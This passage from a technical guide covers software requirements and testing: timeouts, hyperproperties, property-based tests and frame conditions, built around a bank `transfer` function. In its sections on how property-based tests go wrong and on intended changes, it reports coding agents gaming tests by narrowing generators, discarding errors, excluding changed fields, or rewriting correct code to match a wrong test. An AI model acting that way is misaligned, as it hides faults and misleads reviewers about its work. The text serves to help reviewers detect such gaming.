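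Stopping a run can also do damage if the time limit applies in production as well as in tests. Suppose A comes early in the table and B comes near the end. After 5 seconds, `transfer_scan` has taken 30 from A but has not yet reached B, so stopping it then loses the 30. The time limit makes the program violate a safety property that it would otherwise have satisfied.

SAP's developers must set a time limit for every test of the HANA database. In *Taming Timeout Flakiness*, Berndt, Baltes and Bach (2024) ran the same tests repeatedly on unchanged code. About 70 percent of the flaky failures, meaning failures of tests that also pass on the same code, came from time limits.

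The table below shows the trade-off for one test. SAP reruns a failed test up to three times, so Berndt and colleagues estimated a test's average total time as its mean running time plus the expected time for reruns. The last column uses their assumption that a test that hangs once will hang on all three reruns.

| Time limit | Runs that finish in time | Mean running time | Average cost with reruns | Cost if the test hangs |
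|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 85% | 1.55 minutes | 2.25 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 96% | 1.77 minutes | 1.98 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 31 minutes | 100% | 2.12 minutes | 2.12 minutes | 124 minutes |

The developers' 3-minute limit failed 15 percent of runs that would have finished. Only the 31-minute limit let every recorded run finish, but with that limit, giving up on a hanging test takes two hours. Berndt and colleagues preferred 6 minutes because they judged some false failures better than the long waits needed to avoid them all. Across all the tests, setting limits this way removed 80 percent of the false timeouts, even though it lowered the median limit from 15 to 11 minutes.

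Benchmarks for coding agents have the same problem, since an agent that runs out of time may have been close to a correct solution. Version 4.0 of the Terminal-Bench benchmark now gives agents a flat 8 hours per task, and frontier models rarely or never reach the limit.

A reviewer should decide what a time limit is for. If users need an answer within 5 seconds, the limit is a real requirement, and a slower run violates it. If the limit is there only to catch runs that hang, it should be far above any normal running time. pytest-dev, which maintains a plugin that stops Python tests after a set time, recommends the plugin only for tests that hang and warns against using it for precise timings or to detect slowdowns.

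Lamport considers liveness useful in practice, though he accepts that it is pointless in theory, since nobody can wait for ever and only the time limit counts. Proving that a program eventually finishes is easier than proving that it finishes within a given time. A program that never finishes will miss any time limit, and working out why a program must finish helps a developer judge how long it will take.

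### Requirements that no single run settles

Safety and liveness classify sets of traces, and a trace records one run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows that some important requirements cannot be expressed as sets of traces, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in others. It defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. A program satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all traces it can produce is one of those sets.

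Secrecy is the main example. Suppose an agent repairs `transfer_anyone` by adding a check on the caller:

```python
def transfer_leaky(caller, src, dst, amount):
    check(src, amount)                  # error: "invalid amount"
    if owner[src] != caller:
        raise PermissionError("not your account")
    balance[src] -= amount
    balance[dst] += amount
```

A stranger tries to move 60 out of account A. The error is "not your account" if A holds 100 but "invalid amount" if A holds 50, because the function checks the balance before the caller. Both runs correctly refuse the transfer, and only comparing them shows that the message depends on the balance. The stranger can find a whole-number balance of up to a million in about 20 attempts by choosing amounts that halve the remaining range each time. Checking the caller first prevents this.

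The requirement that `transfer_leaky` breaks is noninterference. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) defines it as a relation between traces: any two with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs. For runs π and π′,

(∀π)(∀π′) ( *in*(π) = *in*(π′) ⇒ *out*(π) = *out*(π′) ),

where *in* and *out* cover only what the stranger supplies and sees. A pair of finite runs can refute this, so Clarkson and Schneider call it 2-safety. They proved that checking such a requirement amounts to checking an ordinary safety property of two copies of the program running side by side, which is why a tester can look for leaks by running the code twice with different secrets. Tools that examine one trace at a time will miss the leak. Even a monitor that watches a live system has to compare runs, as Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*,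 explains, because a violation generally involves a set of traces.

A tester can also replace secrecy with a stronger safety property, much as a timeout replaces liveness. An example is the requirement that a stranger always gets the message "not your account". One run can show that a program violates it, and a program that meets it does not leak the balance through its error messages. Like a timeout, it rejects some acceptable programs, such as one that answers every stranger with "request refused".

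Mean response time is Clarkson and Schneider's other case. Suppose the mean over all runs must be at most 1 second. Ten runs of 3 seconds have a mean of 3 seconds, but 40 more runs of 0.4 seconds would bring it down to 0.92. However slow the runs so far, enough quick ones could still bring the mean below 1 second, so strictly speaking no finite set of runs refutes the requirement. Clarkson and Schneider call this hyperliveness.

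Capping the response time of every run, instead of the mean, gives a safety property, but a 10-second run then fails a 1-second cap. In practice, testers estimate the mean from a sample, which gives a probable answer, not a proof, and the sample has to be large enough. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that a pass rate based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

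Hyperproperties can also break when an agent simplifies code. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that randomly prints 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies the requirement that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret, since both 0 and 1 are always possible. A simplified version that always prints the secret bit does only what the original could have done, so it keeps every safety and liveness property of the original, but it reveals the secret. The two-run form of noninterference above does not have this problem, because removing runs from a program cannot create a new pair of runs that disagree.

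### Requirements on the text, and on the agent

Readability depends on a program's text, so it is not even a hyperproperty. Two programs that produce the same set of traces satisfy the same hyperproperties, and comparing their runs cannot tell them apart. Renaming every variable in `transfer` to a random letter makes it harder to read but leaves its behaviour unchanged. Whether `transfer` duplicates an existing function also depends on the text.

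Speed can't be stated in terms of inputs and outputs either, but it is a requirement on runs, because `transfer_scan` and a faster version have different traces when the state includes a clock or a count of the entries read.

Some requirements apply to the agent's run rather than the program's. "The agent deletes no file while repairing `transfer`" is a safety property of the agent's sequence of actions. A complete log of one session shows whether the agent met the requirement that time, but not whether it will next time, because the same agent can act differently on the same task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes safety in such systems as a matter of probability. A reviewer judging one patch needs the log of that session, while a team choosing an agent needs a failure rate from many sessions.

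### Eight requirements on the transfer function

In the table, a property-based test checks a general property on many generated inputs, and an interleaving is one possible order in which the steps of concurrent threads run.

| Requirement | Kind | What would show it broken | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer creates or destroys money | Safety | One run that changes the total | Property-based test |
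| A payment from A to B leaves C alone | Safety | One run that changes C | Comparison of all accounts before and after |
| The agent deletes no file while repairing `transfer` | Safety, on the agent's run | One deletion | Action log and list of changed files |
| Two payments at the same moment cannot spend the same money twice | Safety, for every interleaving | One interleaving that overspends | Runs under many different interleavings |
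| Every valid request eventually gets an answer | Liveness | No finite run | Argument that some quantity must run out, with a generous timeout to catch hangs |
| Error messages tell a stranger nothing about A's balance | Hyperproperty (2-safety) | Two runs that differ only in A's balance and give the stranger different messages | Paired runs with different balances |
| The mean response time over all runs is at most 1 second | Hyperproperty (hyperliveness) | No finite set of runs | Statistical estimate from many timed runs |
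| `transfer` reuses the project's account-lookup function | Text | Duplicate lookup code in the patch | Search for duplicate code, and review |

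## Testing requirements that must hold for every input

A property-based test checks a requirement such as "no transfer creates or destroys money" on many generated inputs, so nobody has to think of each case. Claessen and Hughes introduced the method in *QuickCheck* (2000) with a tool for the programming language Haskell.

For example, reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. If the programmer states this law without swapping the order, QuickCheck can refute it on its first attempt, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

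### The parts of a property-based test

Hypothesis is a similar tool for Python. The Hypothesis test below checks that a transfer leaves the total amount of money unchanged:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

accounts = st.sampled_from(["A", "B", "C"])

@given(src=accounts, dst=accounts, amount=st.integers(0, 100))
def test_total_is_unchanged(src, dst, amount):
    balance.clear()
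    balance.update(A=100, B=100, C=100)
    transfer(src, dst, amount)
    assert sum(balance.values()) == 300
```

The `@given` line contains the generator, which produces the inputs. Here it picks a sender and a recipient from three accounts and an amount from 0 to 100. The `assert` line is the oracle, which checks whether the observed behaviour is correct. It compares totals and needs no expected balance for any particular payment, so the test can use inputs whose results nobody has worked out by hand.

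Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write such a requirement as

(∀*x* ∈ *X*) ( *pre*(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ),

where *x* is an input, *f*(*x*) is the program's output, *pre* is the condition that makes an input valid and *P* is the property. For `transfer`, *x* is the two accounts, the amount and the starting balances. An input is valid if both accounts exist and the sender can afford the amount. The test checks only a sample of *X*. Both QuickCheck and Hypothesis try 100 inputs unless the programmer sets another number, and Claessen and Hughes call their choice of 100 rather arbitrary.

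When a case fails, Hypothesis looks for a simpler one that also fails, which is called shrinking. With `transfer_self`, the first failure might be C paying 73 to itself. The test still fails with an amount of 1 but passes with 0, so Hypothesis keeps the 1. It also fails with account A instead of C, so Hypothesis finally reports that the test fails when A pays 1 to itself. A developer can then see that the self-payment is the cause and that the 73 was incidental. The first version of QuickCheck reported failing inputs without shrinking them. Andy Gill, an early user, added a method that lists smaller variants of a value, such as the branches of a tree, and had the tool search them for another failure.

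### Four ways to find a property

Finding a property worth checking is usually the hard part of property-based testing. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason the method is less popular than ordinary testing. A few patterns make such properties easier to find.

The test above checks that the total stays the same. This is an invariant, a statement that remains true after every operation. Other invariants of the bank are that no balance is negative and that the number of accounts stays the same when money moves.

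A round-trip test does something, undoes it, and checks that the result matches the start. If A pays 30 to B and B pays it back, both should end with their original balances. Programmers often use this pattern for code that saves and loads files, since loading a saved file should return the original data.

A metamorphic property relates two runs whose inputs differ in a known way, without giving the right answer for either. For example, paying 0.40 twice should leave the same balances as paying 0.80 once. `transfer_rounding` breaks this. If A starts with 100 and B with 50, each of the small payments rounds away to nothing, but the single payment leaves 99 and 51. The total is 150 in both runs, so the invariant misses this case. (The amounts have to be exact decimals. Claessen and Hughes warn that the order of additions can change a floating-point result, which could make a correct function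 fail this test by a tiny fraction.)

The remaining pattern compares the program with a model, a second version that may be slow but is easy to get right. `transfer_scan` could be the model for a faster version, which should always agree with it. Its slowness does not matter in a test with three accounts. Claessen and Hughes used a model to check a program that uses an intricate method to look for contradictions in logical statements. Comparing it with a more straightforward program exposed three bugs, all caused by unstated assumptions about the input.

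The table shows which faults each property can expose. "Yes" means at least one input reveals the fault. The last column represents a version of `transfer` that returns without doing anything.

| Property | `transfer_self` | `transfer_rounding` | `transfer_negative` | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total stays the same | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Paying and paying back restores both balances | Yes | Yes | No | No |
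| Two payments have the same effect as one payment of their sum | No | Yes | No | No |
| The balances and errors match a simple model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

`transfer_negative` keeps the total right because the 30 it takes out of B goes into A. Catching it requires either the model or a separate property that every negative amount raises an error. The model catches all four faults because it specifies the exact result, whereas the other properties only constrain it. Even the model misses `transfer_anyone`, because neither the model nor the faulty code checks who is calling. The partial properties are still useful because often there is no model. Naziri and colleagues tested software that serves language models, where a response has no single correct value. Their tests therefore compared two runs, for instance to check that a response does not depend on which other requests the server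 is handling.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose each generated case has a probability *p* of exposing a fault. One case misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent cases all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

`transfer_self` goes wrong only when the sender and the recipient are the same account. If the generator draws both from 1,000 accounts, that happens once in 1,000 cases. A run of 100 cases then catches the fault with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. With fewer accounts, self-payments are more frequent:

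| Accounts to draw from | Chance of a self-payment in one case | Chance that 100 cases catch the fault | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 299 |
| 10 | 10% | 99.997% | 29 |
| 3 | 33.3% | Nearly 100% | 8 |

Changing the generator from 1,000 accounts to three adds no running time and improves the test more than running it thirty times as long. Claessen and Hughes used the same trick to test a program that matches formulas. They drew the names in the formulas from a small set, because two names drawn from all possible strings would almost never be equal.

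The formula is only approximate for real tools, which do not draw every case in the same way. QuickCheck, for example, starts with small inputs and gradually makes them larger. Repeating a test helps only if each run uses a new random seed. With a fixed seed, thirty nightly runs of 100 cases repeat the same 100 cases instead of testing 3,000.

Some faults are rare even with few accounts, such as the earlier example of a function that credits the recipient twice for one particular amount. If the generator draws amounts up to a million, 100 cases have about a 0.01 percent chance of triggering the fault. Someone reading the code would probably notice it sooner.

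For other faults, *p* is zero, so running more cases will never reveal them. The Hypothesis test above uses only whole balances and whole amounts, so `transfer_rounding` passes it every time. A pass is evidence only about inputs the generator can produce, and it is weak evidence about those it rarely produces.

When a test filters its randomly generated inputs, it is easy to misjudge which cases it covers. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list by generating random lists and discarding the unordered ones. Every list with no elements or one element is ordered, but only half of those with two are, and longer lists are rarely ordered. In one run, 81 of the 100 lists had at most one element, which is too short to reveal many mistakes. In the formula-matching program, more than 95 percent of the cases left after filtering were of one easy kind. The program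 passed every test, which Claessen and Hughes say gave a false sense of security.

They solved both problems by generating suitable inputs directly. For `transfer`, that means choosing the sender's balance first and then an amount between zero and that balance. A test that drew amounts up to a million for accounts holding 100 would discard nearly every case. QuickCheck can also count how many cases fall into a category the programmer names. A reviewer can ask an agent for the same count, such as the number of self-payments in 1,000 cases.

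### When models write the properties

Language models can now supply the property, the generator and the oracle. Maaz and colleagues built a bug-hunting agent from a long prompt for Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1. They instructed the agent to read the code and its documentation, propose properties explicitly claimed there, write Hypothesis tests and run them. The agent then judges whether each failure is a real bug. If it decides that the test is at fault, it revises the test and tries again.

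On 933 modules from 100 Python packages, the agent produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them, sampled from the 80 percent that a model had scored highest. They judged 56 percent to be valid bugs and 32 percent to be both valid and worth reporting, but these percentages are rough because the two often disagreed before discussing their verdicts. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a later rubric, 18 were valid. One concerned a function in the numerical library NumPy that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. The function sometimes returned negative numbers, which that distribution cannot produce, and the maintainers merged a fix.

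Python libraries are fairly easy to test because a test can call their functions directly. Naziri and colleagues gave nearly the same prompt to Claude Opus 5 and ran it on ten programs, including the compilers GCC and Clang, the database PostgreSQL and the remote-login program OpenSSH. Most of these programs take text in a specific language, so the generator has to write valid queries, configuration files or C programs. The researchers filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of these bugs after the model's training data ended. Of the remaining 136, maintainers have confirmed 65 and rejected three. They have fixed 23 of the confirmed bugs and have not yet answered the other 68 reports.

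Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. The other 156 were wrong results, which nobody would notice without an oracle. For example, a string-replacement function in the database ArangoDB returned nothing when the string was empty. The test found this by using Python's own `replace` as the model for comparison. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) also reports that bugs of this kind rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The paper compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

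Conventional tools are still better at finding crashes. MetaMut, a program that tests compilers on large amounts of altered source code, found 23 crashes in GCC and Clang. The agent's tests found four, none of which MetaMut found.

Maintainers rejected very few of the reports, but the reports had been heavily filtered. A model discarded the failures it considered false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced every candidate before reporting it. When they sampled 30 unfiltered failures from a separate run, only nine were real bugs. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent. Still, if a property an agent has just written fails, the reviewer should suspect the test at least as much as the code.

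Both studies mostly tested established software, which has documentation of what it should do. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, 78 percent of the properties were stated in the documentation. Code that an agent has just written may have no documentation except the agent's own. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore took the properties from the product requirements document, the description of the application that the coding agent had worked from. The testing agent had to write an initial list of properties before it opened the code. The study compared this agent with a version of the agent by Maaz and colleagues that saw only the code. Both agents used Claude Opus 5 and tested 25 applications that coding agents had built.

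| | Requirements first | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Bugs the other agent missed | 56 | 43 |

The two agents together found 169 bugs, only 70 of which were found by both. Most of the bugs that only the requirements-first agent found were wrong calculations or incorrect transitions between application states. In a photo-sharing application, for instance, following a public account should take effect immediately. The test tried this from six starting points and failed on one, where the user had asked to follow the account while it was still private. Nearly half of the bugs that only the code-reading agent found involved badly formed input. For example, a shopping cart treated an empty quantity as 1.

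These counts depend on a model's judgment, because nobody knows the true number of bugs in the applications. People checked 25 of the candidates and agreed every time on whether the bug was valid. The two agents also had different prompts, so the order of reading may not explain the whole difference. In a more closely matched comparison, properties from the requirements alone uncovered fewer bugs than properties from the code alone. On a set of Python libraries with 365 planted bugs, where both agents received the documentation, the results were close, at 88 and 85 percent. Reading both the requirements and the code seems better than relying on either alone, and the requirements are most useful when they describe more than the code's comments do.

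Input-output tests can also catch faults that property-based tests miss. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 short programs with known faults. Each kind caught 11 of the faults, and together they caught 13. Developers can also feed failing properties back to an agent while it writes the code, as a later section describes.

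### How property-based tests go wrong

Claessen and Hughes found that their errors were divided about evenly among the generators, the properties and the programs. The tests are meant to find mistakes in the program, but a mistake in a generator or property can produce a false alarm or, worse, a meaningless pass.

Some properties are too weak to catch much. Naziri and colleagues describe a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order. A function that loses half the list would pass, so the test must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input. The best way to detect a weak property is to break the code on purpose and run the test again. If the test still passes when `transfer` does nothing, another test is needed to check whether the money arrives. Shukla and colleagues cite a study of 40 Python projects in which each property-based test caught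 about 50 times as many deliberately introduced faults as the average unit test.

Other properties are false. For example, Maaz and colleagues' agent reported a bug in a date library because its `easter()` function returned dates that were not Sundays. The maintainers replied that this was intended, since the function can also give dates in the older Julian calendar. The agent also expected a class called `LookupDict` to behave like a Python dictionary, which the class's maintainer had never intended. A reviewer can look for the sentence in the requirements or documentation that supports a property, and should distrust a property based only on a name or on what seems natural.

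An easy mistake when testing `transfer` is to require that the recipient's balance always rise by the amount paid. When A pays itself, A's balance should stay the same, so this test would reject a correct function and accept `transfer_self`, which raises A's balance by the amount. An agent that edits until this test passes could turn correct code into code that creates money.

The same property could come from the code. `transfer_self` contains the line `new_dst = balance[dst] + amount`, and an agent reading it to infer the intended behaviour would find the property confirmed. Shukla and colleagues saw this happen in a chat application. Its requirements let members with the right permission remove anyone who does not outrank them, including members of equal rank. The code implemented this rule in two places, correctly in the part that carried out removals but incorrectly in the part that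 decided whether to show the button. Both testing agents noticed the conflict. The one that had seen only the code proposed changing the correct part to match the wrong one, which would have made its test pass but broken the requirement. When a property's only source is the code, the test can show that the code is inconsistent, but not which part is wrong.

An agent can also make a failing test pass by narrowing the generator. Suppose the property about the recipient fails when A pays itself. The agent could correct the property, but it is easier to add a line that skips every case in which `src` equals `dst`. The test then passes but can no longer catch `transfer_self`. Naziri and colleagues found a case in the machine-learning library PyTorch, where an agent reported that a function failed when given no dimensions to rearrange, but its final test no longer generated such calls. They recommend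 keeping an agent's bug reports as well as its tests, and having the agent record the inputs it excludes.

Discarding errors has a similar effect. Two of the agent's tests, for PostgreSQL and Clang, ignored any input that the program rejected, so they could not detect a program that wrongly rejects valid input. A `transfer` test written this way would pass a version that refuses every payment. A reviewer can check a patch for filters, calls to Hypothesis's `assume`, narrow ranges and code that catches an error and carries on. Each may be justified, but the agent should be able to identify the valid inputs that each one excludes.

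Sometimes the property is sound but the program's output does not show whether it holds. The job scheduler cronie reads a file containing both settings and jobs, and it never reports how it read a particular line. One of the agent's tests worked around this by using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. The test put the line in question after 1,000 settings, so cronie gave an error only if it read that line as another setting. When no such workaround is available, developers may have to make the program report more of what it does.

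A machine-checked proof goes further than any of these tests because it covers every input in a stated range rather than a sample. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors for inputs under 64 MB, in a model of one type of processor and operating system. But a proof holds only for its own model and specification, as Tolmach and Klaus point out in *The proof is in the spec* (2026).

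## Stating and testing that nothing else changes

Proving that `transfer` meets its specification does not protect account C if the specification covers only A and B. For a payment between two different accounts, a natural specification is

balance′[*src*] = balance[*src*] − *amount* and balance′[*dst*] = balance[*dst*] + *amount*,

where balance′ is the balance after the call. When A pays 30 to B, `transfer_rounding` meets both equations, although it also rounds C's balance. A version that moves 5 from C to a fourth account on the side would meet them too, and would even keep the total right. Ruling these out takes a frame condition, such as "C's balance stays the same".

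Writing frame conditions out one by one soon becomes unmanageable. Suppose a bank's software has 40 kinds of data and 25 operations, and each operation changes three kinds of data. A full specification then needs 25 × 37 = 925 statements that something stays the same, and a 41st kind of data could add 25 more. *"And nothing else"* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1993) describes how specifications grow long and hard to change in this way. The problem is worst in object-oriented programs, where one type of object inherits operations from another. If a savings account inherits `transfer` from an ordinary account and adds a field for accrued interest, the list of unchanged things written for the ordinary account cannot include that field.

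Borgida and colleagues relate this to the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the problem of describing an action's effects without listing everything it does not change. Adding "and nothing else changes" rarely works, because a payment usually has to write a log entry too. If another part of the specification requires that entry, no program can satisfy both requirements.

### Three ways to state it

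The most direct remedy is to list what an operation may modify and treat everything else as fixed. Several specification languages have a `modifies` clause for this. For `transfer`, the list would contain `balance[src]`, `balance[dst]` and the log. The list has to be precise, since `modifies balance` would permit changes to every account. It must also include anything changed by the functions the operation calls.

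Borgida and colleagues adapt a different remedy, explanation closure, which starts from the data and names the only operations that may change it. For any account *k*:

If balance′[*k*] ≠ balance[*k*], the operation was a transfer with *k* as sender or recipient, a deposit into *k*, or a withdrawal from *k*.

A specification can state that an account's balance changes only through operations that involve that account. If A pays B, C's balance must therefore stay the same. The general statement replaces a separate frame condition for every operation that leaves balances alone, but it must list every operation that changes them. If a developer adds a monthly fee, the statement becomes false until someone adds the fee to the list, which is a useful reminder to keep the list complete. Borgida and colleagues also outline an algorithm that generates such statements from specifications written in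 a restricted language.

The third remedy belongs to separation logic, a system for proving facts about programs that change memory. Its frame rule, as Reynolds (2002) gives it in *Separation Logic*, allows a proof about a small part of memory to carry over to a larger one:

from {*p*} *c* {*q*}, infer {*p* ∗ *r*} *c* {*q* ∗ *r*}.

Here *p* describes the memory before the program *c* runs, *q* describes it afterwards, and *r* describes some other part, using no variable that *c* modifies. The symbol ∗ means "and, in a separate part of memory". If each balance has its own memory cell and A ↦ 100 means that A's cell holds 100, then

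from {A ↦ 100 ∗ B ↦ 50} `transfer(A, B, 30)` {A ↦ 70 ∗ B ↦ 80},
infer {A ↦ 100 ∗ B ↦ 50 ∗ C ↦ 20.40} `transfer(A, B, 30)` {A ↦ 70 ∗ B ↦ 80 ∗ C ↦ 20.40}.

The inference is sound because a specification in this logic also rules out any use of existing cells that *p* does not describe. A version that rounds C's balance uses a cell other than A and B, so it does not satisfy the first line. The specification needs ∗ rather than an ordinary "and" because two names can refer to the same cell, and a change made through one name then alters the other. The ∗ requires A and B to be different cells, so the first line does not cover a payment from A to itself. Such payments, which `transfer_self` handles incorrectly, need their own specification.

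O'Hearn (2019), in a later article also called *Separation Logic*, explains that the rule lets a specification describe only the memory that a procedure uses. Without the rule, even a short procedure that deletes a tree would need extra statements about what stays the same to prove that its calls to itself are correct. Using the rule requires a formal proof of the code, but a reviewer who only wants to test a patch can use the list of permitted changes directly.

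### Comparing the state before and after

The test records the state before and after the operation and finds every difference. It then discards the permitted differences and passes only if no others remain.

```python
from decimal import Decimal

def changed(before, after):
    return {k for k in before.keys() | after.keys()
            if before.get(k) != after.get(k)}

def test_other_accounts_stay_the_same():
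    balance.clear()
    balance.update(A=100, B=50, C=Decimal("20.40"))
    before = dict(balance)
    transfer("A", "B", 30)
    assert changed(before, balance) - {"A", "B"} == set()
```

`transfer_rounding` fails this test because C remains in the set of differences. The function `changed` checks the accounts in either table, so it also detects an account that appears or disappears. The same comparison can serve as the oracle of a property-based test that varies the accounts and amounts.

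Small mistakes can make the test useless. Writing `before = balance` creates a second name for the same table instead of a copy, so the two always match. If the table holds objects with their own fields, `dict(balance)` still shares those objects with the original, so the test needs a deep copy. Even with a proper copy, the test detects the rounding only if C's starting balance has a fraction.

To guard against such mistakes, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides the damage?* (2026) injected known damage into every database system before the experiment and checked that the comparison detected it. The study scored each trial by comparing the database's state before and after, and never counted the agent's own account as evidence.

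The test above permits any change to A and B, so a `transfer` that does nothing passes it. A second test is needed that expects balances of 70 and 80. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, combines both checks. Each task lists the expected changes and the number of each, and any other insertion, deletion or update makes the task fail. *ComplexMCP* (2026) instead counts the elements that changed when they should not have. A count helps with comparing agents or locating a fault, but one wrongly altered account is enough reason to refuse to merge a payment function.

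### When the call fails

The third test in the original suite tries to move 200 out of A and expects an error, but it never looks at the balances afterwards. A payment that fails should change no balance at all, so its list of permitted changes to the table is empty:

```python
import pytest

def test_failed_transfer_changes_nothing():
    balance.clear()
    balance.update(A=100, B=50, C=Decimal("20.40"))
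    before = dict(balance)
    with pytest.raises(Exception):
        transfer("A", "Bb", 30)      # no such account
    assert balance == before
```

A test that checked only for the error would pass `transfer_anyone`, even though the 30 it took from A is lost. The last line catches this, and it catches `transfer_negative` and `transfer_rounding` for the same reason. `transfer_scan` fails one step earlier because it raises no error. It takes 30 from A, reaches the end of the table without finding the recipient, and returns.

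Only `transfer_self` passes, because it looks up both balances before storing either. An agent that repaired `transfer_anyone` by copying that order would pass this test but introduce the fault with self-payments. Checking that the recipient exists before changing any balance avoids both problems.

An operation can also fail partway through for reasons unrelated to its input, such as a lack of memory. Fetzer, Högstedt and Felber (*Automatic Detection and Masking of Non-Atomic Exception Handling*, 2004) built a tool that runs a program repeatedly and makes a different function call fail each time. After each failure, it compares the objects involved, and everything they refer to, with their state before the call. They found a bug in a linked list from a widely used Java library. When a program tried to add several elements and an element after the first was invalid, the list raised the right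 error and inserted nothing, but it still increased its recorded size, which soon caused a fatal error.

On average, 20 to 25 percent of the methods in their ten Java programs had faults of this kind in their own code. The share is probably lower in practice, because about half the cases disappeared when the researchers stopped injecting errors into trivial methods that are unlikely to fail. The faulty methods also left the state intact in 20 to 30 percent of the injected failures, so one failed call that changes nothing is weak evidence that the next failed call will also change nothing.

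### Which state to record

A comparison can only find changes in the state it records. The balances in these examples are stored in one Python table, but a real payment function may also change state in many other places.

| State | How to compare it | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Database rows | Every row of every table, matched by key | A payment deletes a dormant account |
| Database permissions and settings | Exported lists | A user gains access to other accounts |
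| Files | File names and a hash (a short fingerprint) of each file's contents | A payment overwrites last month's statement |
| Global variables | Deep copies | A payment changes the precision of all later decimal arithmetic |
| Network calls | A stand-in for the outside service that records each call | A customer gets two payment notices |

Tests need a stand-in for network calls because sending a message may leave no trace in the program's state. Fetzer and colleagues' comparison did not cover such external effects. Comparing two snapshots also misses any change that is undone before the second snapshot. A function could set C to zero and restore it before returning, and the test would pass even if another thread had read the zero in between.

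Unwanted changes to global variables can stay harmless for a long time. *Reliable Testing* (Gyori, Shi and colleagues, 2015) describes a test in the data-processing system Hadoop that altered a shared directory path and never restored it. No other test read the path until developers later added one, which began to fail intermittently after a new version of Java changed the test order. The paper's tool, PolDet, would have reported the first test as soon as it was added, because it compares memory and files before and after every test.

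Recording everything is rarely practical. PolDet often ran out of memory when it included the variables of outside libraries, so the researchers limited it to the project's own classes. It monitored files only in the working directory and the temporary directory. A reviewer can similarly start with the data that the changed code can write to, then add any other data whose loss would be serious.

### Changes that are supposed to happen

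A correct payment may add a line to a log, update the date of A's last activity and refresh a cache of recent balances. A test usually catches more errors if it limits how these may change than if it leaves them all out of the comparison. For a log, it can require that the old entries remain in order, followed by exactly one new entry. For dates, it can run with a fixed clock and allow only A's and B's to change.

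Caches are harder to check, because their contents can change without changing what a caller sees. The test can read all the balances through the program's normal functions, clear the cache and read them again. If A's balance is 100 the first time and 70 the second, the payment updated the table but left an old value in the cache.

Gyori and colleagues used a similar standard, counting a change as relevant if someone could write a reasonable test, using the program's normal functions, whose result depended on it. On 26 Java projects with 6,105 tests, PolDet first reported 575 tests that left something changed. Excluding a few known sources of noise, such as internal counters and timestamps, reduced this to 324, of which 194 were relevant. The 324 reports came from 46 variables, and for 43 of these the reports were either all relevant or all irrelevant. A developer can therefore settle most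 reports by deciding once for each variable whether changes to it matter.

Each exclusion can also hide a fault. Gyori and colleagues could stop PolDet from reporting anything by excluding enough fields, but this hid the real problems along with the false alarms. An agent that edits until the tests pass could likewise hide a fault by adding C to the set of permitted changes, much as it could by narrowing a generator. A reviewer should check that there is a reason for each entry in that set.

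### Whether agents write such tests

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 tasks that each involved writing tests for existing software. The tests had to pass on the working code and fail once the researchers replaced the relevant part with code that did nothing. A language model also checked the tests against an expert-written list of required cases. The best system, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, succeeded on 44 percent of attempts.

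The agents tested what a function should do but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. Raghavendra and colleagues based this finding on failed submissions, so it does not show how often agents omit such tests overall, and newer models may do better. Still, a reviewer has little reason to assume an agent's own tests check frame conditions.

One task concerned `handle_mail_rule`, a function in the document management program paperless-ngx that applies a user's rule to incoming mail. GPT-5.4 tested a case in which the messages had already been seen. The test checked that the function returned 0, made no calls to the mail server's functions and left two messages in the mailbox. All three conditions also hold if the function does nothing, so the test passed on the broken code.

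Two of those checks verify that nothing happened, so they are reasonable frame conditions for mail that the rule should ignore. They do not test the function adequately because the agent did not pair them with a case in which something must happen. The experts' solution used messages that the rule had to mark as read, move or delete. In the deletion case, the mailbox shrinks from three messages to one, which the do-nothing version cannot reproduce. But a count of one does not show that the right message survived, so a stricter test would also compare the remaining message with its copy from before the call.

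## Checking an agent's patch for edits and actions nobody asked for

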